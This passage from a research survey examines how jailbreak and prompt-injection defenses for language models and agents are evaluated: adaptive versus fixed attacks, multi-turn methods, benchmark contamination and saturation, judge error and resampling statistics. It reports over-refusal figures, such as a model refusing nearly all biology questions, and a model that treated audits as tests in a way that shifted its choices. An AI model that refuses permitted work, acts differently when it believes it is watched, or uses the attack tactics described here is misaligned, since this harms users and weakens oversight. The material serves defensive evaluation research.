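Zhan and colleagues also measured how much it helps to tailor an attack to a specific defense. They optimized some strings against an undefended agent and others against the defended agent, then tested both sets on the defended agent.

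| Defense | Agent | Strings made without the defense | Strings made for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Designing the attack for the defense added 26 to 52 points. Testing with a powerful generic attack can therefore still overstate robustness, as it did for the image detector in *The Odds are Odd*. The study's main limits are that it used small, old models and gave the attacker more access than outsiders have to commercial systems.

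He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defense, they took the success rates of the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack, then averaged each rate across defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

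The two averages come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the more resource-intensive adaptive ones on only 40, which they selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. This selection could exaggerate the gap, but some of the attackers were small models and budgets were modest, which could understate it. The average ASR over all attack methods on Qwen3-4B is more informative.

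| Defense | Five fixed attacks | Six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

The undefended model fared about the same on both tests, so the rise for PIGuard probably reflects lost protection. MetaSecAlign kept most of its benefit here but offered almost none in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The results are compatible because that study used stronger attackers and a different underlying model, but they mean that a modest adaptive test can also overstate robustness.

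Government testers found a similar gap on a leading commercial model of the time. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

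The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks in one simulated workplace and measured them on others, so the 81% does not come from tailoring an attack to each task. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments. The testers finished the attacks before the final measurement, so the attack set was still fixed, but it was made for the current model. A benchmark can therefore overstate robustness largely because its attacks were made for other models.

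CAISI also repeated attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would be almost certain. The 80% rate therefore suggests that some attacks failed almost every time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old, but newer models also fail under sustained attack. The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, although the number of successes differed sharply between models. A single success among so many attempts does not mean a model is easy to attack.

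### Defenses that kept a low ASR

He and colleagues also built a defense called RETA, which held up in their own tests. Before each action, the agent writes down whether the action follows from the user's task and whether the incoming text is trying to redirect it. An attacker can keep rewriting the incoming text but cannot change the user's task, so the agent can reliably check its actions against that task.

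RETA was trained to reject injections while completing the user's task. An attacker model generated these injections beforehand and was rewarded for using strategies unlike those it had already found. On Qwen3-4B, RETA's average ASR was 2.9% against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.8% against fixed attacks and 3.8% against adaptive ones. No single adaptive attack method exceeded 7.5% on either model.

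A further experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests why RETA did better. The hardest adaptive attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.5% on the undefended model. Training against fixed attacks alone reduced this only to 50%, while training on the varied generated attacks reduced it to 17.5% and the full method to 7.5%. Generating new attacks was not enough without variety. In an earlier trial, a different attacker model kept producing the same two kinds of injection, and training on them raised the ASR of an unfamiliar attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

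RETA only slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 61.9% to 60.8%. In some of the defense's remaining failures, the agent recognized an instruction as untrusted and then followed it anyway.

The evidence for RETA is promising but limited. Its developers ran the tests, and none of the six attack methods had been designed to defeat its reasoning step. An observed ASR of 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. RETA has not been tested against a crowd of human attackers like the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

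Another group of defenses restricts what the agent can do, even if an injection fools the model. *CaMeL* keeps the instructions that control the agent separate from the data it reads. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to data and enforce rules based on them, Progent limits which tools the agent may use, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a simpler restriction, keeping secrets out of prompts where possible.

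Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems. These systems plan the agent's actions before reading untrusted data, so an injection could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. The study by He and colleagues also excluded them, because the researchers found no fair common test. The high failure rates in the two studies are therefore not direct evidence about these systems.

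Narisetty, Kore and colleagues did test Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). They work for LaunchSafe, a security company that builds its own tools on this approach. Progent checks each proposed tool call against permissions that a language model writes and updates. The adaptive attack targeted that model by describing the malicious action as a harmless, already approved step. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the table gives the average ASR over three runs.

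| Simulated application | No defense | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The static-to-adaptive gap is slightly negative, which is possible because the adaptive attack was a different attack, not just a longer search. Narisetty and colleagues think the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the attack may have been weak. They used one handwritten template and did not try attacks that stay within the agent's existing permissions. Progent's developers reported a similar result, with an ASR of about 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks.

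Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1% with the fixed attack and 25.8% with the adaptive one, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. CaMeL's developers report a smaller loss, with 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They also report that no injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. However, they demonstrated ways to leak information indirectly, and they do not claim to prevent injections that only produce a misleading summary.

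### What the results imply for dialogues

In almost all of these tests, the attacker could make many attempts, but each attempt was a single prompt or a piece of planted text. Zhan and colleagues evaluated one exchange between user and agent, and He and colleagues left multi-turn attacks for future work. The results still support one firm conclusion about jailbreaks. An attacker who may send up to $T$ messages can choose to send only one, so for the same defense and goals,

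$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_T} \mathrm{ASR}(A) \;\ge\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_1} \mathrm{ASR}(A),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_T$ is the set of attackers limited to $T$ messages. RPO and Circuit Breakers failed against single prompts, so they also fail against the best multi-turn attacker. The reverse does not follow, and a defense that withstands every single prompt may still give way over a conversation.

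This argument does not apply to injection defenses, although most of the evidence is about them. Someone who plants text in an email usually cannot hold a conversation with the agent, and a user attempting a jailbreak does not need to plant anything. Defenses such as CaMeL and Progent control an agent's actions, so they offer little protection against harmful text written by a chatbot.

The size of the gap for dialogues is also uncertain, because none of these studies tested both a fixed set of replayed dialogues and an adaptive multi-turn attacker against the same defense and goals. The closest evidence comes from the Llama model that resisted ActorAttack after training but still failed against X-Teaming. The difference between the two success rates shows how badly a model trained against one source of dialogues can fail against another, but it doesn't measure the gap between fixed and adaptive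 attacks, because both attackers were live.

The gap between the adaptive and fixed attack success rates (ASR) cannot exceed 100 points minus the fixed ASR. The scripted dialogues in *MultiBreak* succeeded in 68.2% of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, so the gap there can be at most about 32 points if the adaptive test counts success in the same way. A gap above 90 points requires a fixed ASR below 10%.

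## What does a near-zero score on an old benchmark mean?

A near-zero attack success rate (ASR) on an old benchmark means that the judge found almost no harmful replies to one set of recorded attacks. The target may be robust, but it could also score near zero because its developer trained it on those attacks, or because it recognizes their wording, refuses every request on the subject, or gives harmful replies that the judge misses. Several of these can be true at once, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

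### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result on some further test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real robustness | Attack the same goals with strong adaptive attackers | ASR stays low as the budget grows, and the target still answers harmless requests |
| Training on the published attacks | Compare them with unpublished attacks made in the same way | The unpublished attacks succeed more often |
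| Recognition of familiar wording | Reword the attacks, and put the old wording around harmless requests | The reworded attacks succeed more often, or the target refuses the harmless requests |
| Blanket refusal | Ask plainly worded harmless questions on the same subjects | The target refuses these too |
| Missed successes | Have people read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed | Some of the replies are harmful |

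A benchmark is contaminated when its items, or close variants, are in a model's training data. Anthropic warns in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that many ability tests may be contaminated, which would let a model repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. On a contaminated jailbreak benchmark, the model would have learned to refuse particular texts.

Comparing published with unpublished attacks is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. A tester can check this with an older model, $M_0$, trained before the benchmark came out. For a newer model $M$, the estimated effect of contamination is

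$$C(M) = \left[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}(M) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pub}}(M)\right] - \left[\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}}(M_0) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{pub}}(M_0)\right],$$

where "pub" stands for the published attacks and "new" for the unpublished ones. Suppose both sets succeed 40% of the time on the older model, while on the newer one the published set succeeds 2% of the time and the unpublished set 15%. Contamination would then account for about 13 points. The fall from 40% to 15% would need another explanation, which could be real progress.

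A model can also react to the style of an attack without having seen the benchmark. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a test that surrounds harmless questions with elaborate justifications or an academic setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of these questions. In one case, a medical student with a long backstory asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined, partly because the backstory seemed designed to establish legitimacy, while Opus 4.6 answered. Suspicion of long pretexts would lower the ASR on any attack set that relies on them, but an attacker could avoid that suspicion by dropping the pretext.

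Familiar wording may also lead a model to treat a prompt as a test. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits looked for misaligned behaviour in general and did not replay jailbreak sets, so they offer only indirect evidence about old benchmarks.

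According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A jailbreak set on those subjects would show an ASR near zero even if the model could not tell a harmful request from a student's question. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, so a judge may be scoring a different model's reply. Refusing whole subjects provides some protection, but it makes the model less useful, and an attacker may get around it by disguising the subject.

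Judge error alone rarely explains a near-zero score. For a true ASR of 50% to appear as 1%, the judge would have to miss 98% of the successes. Only one of the four existing judges that Jiang and colleagues checked on *Red Queen* had a miss rate that high. A weak judge can much more easily hide a rate of a few percent. Reading a sample of replies helps, but a small sample cannot rule out rare failures. If human reviewers find no harmful replies among 100 randomly chosen from those the judge passed, up to about 3% of such replies could still be harmful at 95% confidence.

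### The life of one dataset

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) contains 537 dialogues with 2,912 prompts. Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI describe how they built it in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). They hired experienced red teamers, people who look for ways around a model's safeguards, to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The red teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in HarmBench.

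Each attacker had up to 30 minutes with an ordinary chat interface and no information about colleagues' attempts. If the first attacker got only part of the harmful answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and a third attacker tried if the reviewer rejected it. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o then also classified the reply as harmful. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

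Li and colleagues compared the human attackers with six automated single-turn attacks. Two of the defenses, RR (also known as Circuit Breakers) and CYGNET, alter the model's internal activity to block harmful output. LAT trains the model against disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. The table shows the share of the 240 goals reached.

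| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on CYGNET, a closed system, so they took its two zeros from its developers' paper and warn against comparing them directly with the human result. RR and LAT provide cleaner evidence. Both had looked strong against automated attacks, but people still reached more than half of the goals against each.

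The results do not isolate the effect of using several turns, because the human attackers could also adapt and choose among three randomness settings, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench goals took more than one turn, but a single well-chosen message might also have achieved some of those goals.

Even the human attackers' success rates were only lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues later used a trained attacker model to achieve 100% of HarmBench goals against Circuit Breakers. The set-ups differed, but the rise from 8.3% to 51.7% to 100% shows how much an estimate of one defense's robustness can depend on the attacker.

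Li and colleagues removed many attacks related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before publishing the dialogues as a fixed attack set. The reported success rates imply about 685 successes on HarmBench goals and another 22 in a separate biosecurity experiment, so roughly a quarter of the successful attacks seem to be missing from the 537 dialogues. A low ASR on MHJ therefore provides little evidence about how well a defense handles some of the most dangerous subjects.

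Li and colleagues also removed all the models' replies from MHJ. Anyone who replays it has to let the new target model generate its own replies or supply them from somewhere else, and that choice could change the score.

Like other sets of selected attacks, MHJ includes only attacks that worked, so testers should expect a lower ASR on a newer model even if that model is no safer. To find out whether the set has aged, they would have to replay it in the same way on successive models, with the original four defended models as a baseline.

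*M2S* (2025) converts MHJ's conversations into single prompts and compares their success with the originals'. Li and colleagues had suggested this kind of conversion as future work. The comparison helps show whether an attack needs several turns, but it does not measure how much less effective the original dialogues have become over time.

Developers of newer models have had time to train on MHJ, deliberately or not. The dataset appeared in August 2024, and the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025, so contamination was possible, though these dates don't show that it happened. Including the prompts in general training would also have a different effect from safety training that pairs them with refusals. The published files contain no replies, so a developer would have to write the refusals separately.

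Publishing the dialogues can also help attackers. Li and colleagues recommend MHJ for training and testing models that write multi-turn attacks, and for designing automated attacks that imitate successful human tactics. If defenders and attackers both learn from the same dialogues, the ASR from replaying those dialogues may fall while the same tactics still work when reworded.

### Saturation in developers' own tests

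In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its standard single-turn safety tests were saturated, with recent models refusing almost all clearly harmful requests and answering almost all harmless ones. The tests could no longer detect changes between models or show where to improve.

Anthropic kept its standard set of about 6,000 handwritten prompts and added an experimental set of 140,000 generated ones, half harmful and half harmless, in 14 policy areas. It made the harmful requests in the new set less explicit. The table shows the results.

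| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.18% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.28% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.40% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.62% | 6.01% |

The harmful half of the new set was nearly saturated from the start. The harmless half did separate the models, although Opus 4.6 was near the limit there too. Changing the style of a request may therefore not be enough to make a test harder, at least when each request is a single message written in advance.

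A larger set can detect differences that are too small to matter. The 0.10-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was statistically significant because the set was so large, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the replies. A small set can miss real differences. Distinguishing a true ASR of 0.5% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 4,700 attacks per model, and MHJ has 537.

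Anthropic's multi-turn tests had not reached near-zero failure rates. Claude plays the user, following tactics and objectives that policy experts have written, and the tested model replies. Anthropic ran each of 98 test cases ten times on Opus 4.6. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 82% of these conversations, while 99.75% of its replies to single risky messages were harmless. The two tests use different grading rules, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone.

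The multi-turn tests found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in any risk area, but saturation may not be the reason. The margin of error on the self-harm result was 11 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Anthropic also says that it does not intend these tests as static benchmarks, and it keeps expanding them.

Scores near a test's limit can move away from it again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported the following rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests, measured without the filters and monitoring Anthropic adds in production.

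| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1's failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47% when Anthropic added the instructions that the model receives on Anthropic's consumer website. This moved it from worst of the four models to nearly level with the best. Whether this test looks saturated therefore depends on which model the tester chooses and whether it has those instructions.

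The score also depends on how strictly replies are graded. Anthropic grades these replies strictly so that it can see more kinds of failure. Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, and a more lenient judge might have passed them. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34% of them with it, so blanket refusal can't explain its low failure rate on the website.

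A developer can have good reasons to replace a test before its scores reach the limit. When Anthropic retired a multi-turn test of influence operations and platform manipulation, it presented the change as broader coverage and did not call the old test saturated. The replacement has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, includes less obvious forms of manipulation, and counts partial help as harmful.

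Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters also fully saturate a fixed test of whether they flag harmful examples. Outside testers who could adapt their requests still got useful components by splitting attacks into tasks that Anthropic's policy allows. However, every working exploit also depended on a second, weaker model.

These are Anthropic's own tests, so they do not show that public benchmarks are saturated. A public test can be saturated for one model but not for another. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but it was still informative for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

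Testers can pair HarmBench's goals with any attack. The old automated attacks had almost stopped working against RR, but human attackers and trained models still reached many of the same goals, so the goals remained useful even though the attacks had gone stale. To show that StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden questions with its own scoring method, is saturated, testers would need separate scores from a stated attack and judge.

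### Overfitting without reading the test

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without seeing its contents. Suppose a developer builds 50 versions of a filter, all with a true ASR of 5%, and tests each on the same 240 attacks. If the versions' failures are independent, the lowest measured ASR will be about 2% by luck. A developer who picks that version and reports its score understates its true ASR by more than half.

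Feedback from earlier scores can make the problem much worse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this in competitions where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden test set. A contestant can submit random answers, keep the submissions that happen to score well, and combine them by majority vote.

Suppose a contestant submits 500 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half the submissions would score slightly above 50%. A majority vote among those would score about 65% on the leaderboard, because the contestant used the published scores to learn about the test set, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

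Blum and Hardt proposed revealing less. Their method, the Ladder, announces a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. If $s_t$ is the error rate of submission $t$ on the hidden set, $R_t$ the announced best and $\eta$ the minimum improvement, then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} [s_t]_\eta & \text{if } s_t < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $[s_t]_\eta$ is the score rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. A contestant whose submission is only slightly better, or worse, just sees the old number again. This makes it much harder to collect small lucky gains and combine them.

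For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, Blum and Hardt proved that the announced best score stays within about

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true best, up to a constant factor. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The number of submissions therefore matters far less under the Ladder, because it enters only through a logarithm.

The guarantee is too loose for a small jailbreak benchmark. With 537 items and 100 submissions, the error bound is about 27 percentage points even before the constant is included. The Ladder may be much more accurate in practice, but its proof can't be used to distinguish a defense with an ASR of 1% from one with 5%.

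The Ladder also assumes that the test items stay hidden, so it doesn't help with dialogues that a developer can download and use for training. Even a private set may leak when a tester runs it on a commercial model, since every message goes to the developer's servers. Even if the set stays hidden, the Ladder protects only the estimate for attacks like those in the set, and an attacker can use others.

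### Would a fresh test keep the same ranking?

Evidence from image classification suggests that reusing a test set may do less damage than these examples imply. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested existing classifiers.

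Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the classifiers ranked in largely the same order, and an improvement on the old test usually came with a larger one on the new test. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, the improvements should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that overfitting through reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

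If jailbreak benchmarks behaved the same way, an old set would understate the ASR but still show which target was safer. Both could be true when the new dialogues come from the same kind of source as the old ones. The ImageNet result gives much less reason to expect this when an attacker chooses the dialogues, because nobody selected the new ImageNet pictures to defeat a particular classifier.

A target with a lower attack success rate (ASR) on random dialogues can still fail on more goals when an attacker tries many dialogues. Suppose there are 100 harmful goals and 1,000 possible dialogues for each. Target A complies with half of the dialogues for 20 of the goals and none for the rest, so its ASR on random dialogues is 10%. Target B complies with one dialogue for every goal, so its ASR is 0.1%, and it looks a hundred times safer. But an attacker who can try all 1,000 dialogues for each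 goal achieves 20 goals against A and all 100 against B.

The human attacks behind MHJ produced a milder version of this reversal. CYGNET had the lowest ASR against automated attacks, yet human attackers reached more goals against it than against RR. That comparison combines results from two papers, but RR and LAT went through the same tests. The automated attacks together reached 20 goals against RR and 24 against LAT, a difference that could easily be chance, while human attackers reached 124 against RR and 181 against LAT.

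## How much of an adaptive score comes from the budget and the judge?

A high adaptive ASR may reflect a large budget or a lenient judge more than a weak defense. If a target occasionally fails at random, an attacker with enough attempts will eventually get a failure. If a judge sometimes mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one, enough attempts will produce that mistake too. Adaptive attackers usually make many more attempts than a replay test does, so both problems affect adaptive scores more.

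### Five attacks under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues built *MT-JailBench* to compare attacks that researchers had originally tested with different budgets and judges. They ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench goals, against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. Two were Crescendo and X-Teaming. A third, Chain of Attack, prepares a sequence of messages, measures how close in meaning each reply comes to the goal, and backtracks or retries when the conversation drifts. Foot-In-The-Door moves from a harmless request to the goal in small steps. ActorBreaker builds a conversation around an "actor" connected to the goal and switches to another if the first fails.

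The larger budget kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Zhang and colleagues scored the results first with each attack's own judge, then by requiring three judges to agree. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door give yes-or-no verdicts, and the one from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming rates harm on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of goals reached on GPT-5.

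| Attack | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | Own judge, up to 10 | All three judges, up to 50 | All three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looks like the best attack in the first column, where it achieves 129 of the 159 goals. The smaller budget alone cuts this to 73 and the agreement rule alone cuts it to 33, so the judge matters more than the budget for this attack. Together, the two changes cut it to 18.

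Crescendo had the lowest score under the original conditions, 57 points behind Chain of Attack, but it lost little under the strict conditions and scored 7 points higher than Chain of Attack there. X-Teaming lost more than half of its successes but still came first. On the other three targets, Crescendo came first under the strict conditions, achieving 45.9% to 67.3% of goals, and X-Teaming came second.

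The strict figures likely understate the true success rates. Banning restarts disables part of X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, though a real attacker can usually open a new chat. Requiring three judges to agree discards a genuine success whenever one of them misses it. An attack guided by a lenient judge may also stop before it gets a reply that a stricter judge would accept. Even so, an attacker that reaches a quarter of its goals in ten exchanges has found a real weakness in GPT-5.

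### Which parts of an attack mattered

Zhang and colleagues then swapped components between attacks, starting from Crescendo. Replacing the component that writes Crescendo's messages with one from another attack lowered the ASR substantially. Changing how the attack repairs failed messages, or how it decides whether to continue, retry or restart, had a smaller effect.

Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Reading the replies may explain their lead, but the attacks also differ in other ways. SEMA, which plans its messages in advance, beat Crescendo on GPT-4.1-mini.

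Some high scores do not depend on an unusually large budget. A new attack, CrescendoX, combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's repair and control rules. With a controlled budget and the five-point judge, it beat both parent attacks on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5 it reached 38.7% of goals, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o behind each of three defenses, and CrescendoX reached at least 79% of goals in every case.

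### What repeated attempts achieve on their own

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

This gives the 64% mentioned earlier for $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$, and about 98% for $p = 1\%$ and $k = 392$.

The second case resembles a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. On a Llama 2 model, an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and a gradient attack called GCG scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per goal and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single reply. The original study concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, but the two percentages measure different things.

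The formula needs a separate $p$ for each goal because an average can be misleading. If each of 100 goals has a 2% chance per attempt, 50 attempts per goal will reach about 64 of them. If two goals always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is the same, but 50 attempts per goal will reach only two.

Attempts at the same goal may not be independent either. An attacker that learns from failure raises its chances with each attempt, while a target that retains earlier attempts may become more likely to refuse. A target sampled with little randomness may repeat the same refusal. In CAISI's hijacking tests, for example, retrying raised the success rate far less than it would have if the attempts had been independent with the same average success rate.

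Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between goals. Feng and Liu also worked on SEMA. Their model treats each goal's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the expected share of goals reached is then about

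$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many goals have almost no chance per attempt, so the ASR approaches 100% slowly.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the simple formula applied to each goal's observed success rate. The simple method underestimates because it assigns zero risk to any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts. A goal with a true success chance of 0.5% per attempt has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one.

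The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the letters of a request started behind ADV-LLM, a trained attacker. It was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of goals, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

Evaluators should label any ASR extrapolated beyond the tested budget as a forecast, because the fitted curve may not hold there. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* fitted the growth of ASR with a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, and used it to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution did not fit its data, because attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals but never in 100 attempts for many others.

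### Is a conversation just another way of resampling?

*Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the success of multi-turn attacks resembles resampling, or asking again until the target happens to comply. If so, a high multi-turn ASR would show that the target is inconsistent, but not that it is especially vulnerable in conversations.

Plain resampling can be powerful. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

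This evidence has limits. Chouldechova and colleagues set the model's randomness far higher than a normal chat product would. They also point out that many of the 160 requests are barely harmful, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model may answer those after a few tries without a real safety failure.

For a closer comparison, *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained two attackers against an AI agent with guardrails, one limited to a single message and the other to three turns. On the hardest tasks, they reached similar peak success rates during training, 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with several. The single-turn attacker had a larger text allowance but settled on messages of about 70 tokens (word fragments). Three turns may be too few for a gradual approach to help.

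Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs varied plans. They ran Crescendo's message writer up to 15 times per goal with the same general plan and high randomness, and X-Teaming's with a new plan each time. Crescendo's success rate rose faster, but the two ended at comparable levels. Repeating one good plan can apparently work as well as inventing new ones, although each run is still an adaptive conversation.

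The clearest evidence against pure resampling comes from a control by Jain and colleagues. Attackers with memory won some contests, while attackers without it won none in the same number of attempts. If luck explained the wins, both groups should have done about equally well. Novikova and colleagues also found that remembering failures helped when the number of queries was the same. Both studies compare one adaptive setup with another, so they show that memory can help but not that a conversation is better than many single prompts.

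Song and colleagues compared single prompts with multi-turn dialogues for the same goals, and the dialogues succeeded more often when each got one attempt. But one attempt at a dialogue sends several messages, and a different attacker wrote the single prompts. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, which gives each multi-turn attack one conversation of up to five turns and each single-turn attack roughly the same number of calls to the target.

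In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks, deleted the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Many conversations were therefore longer than necessary, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to discover the later messages.

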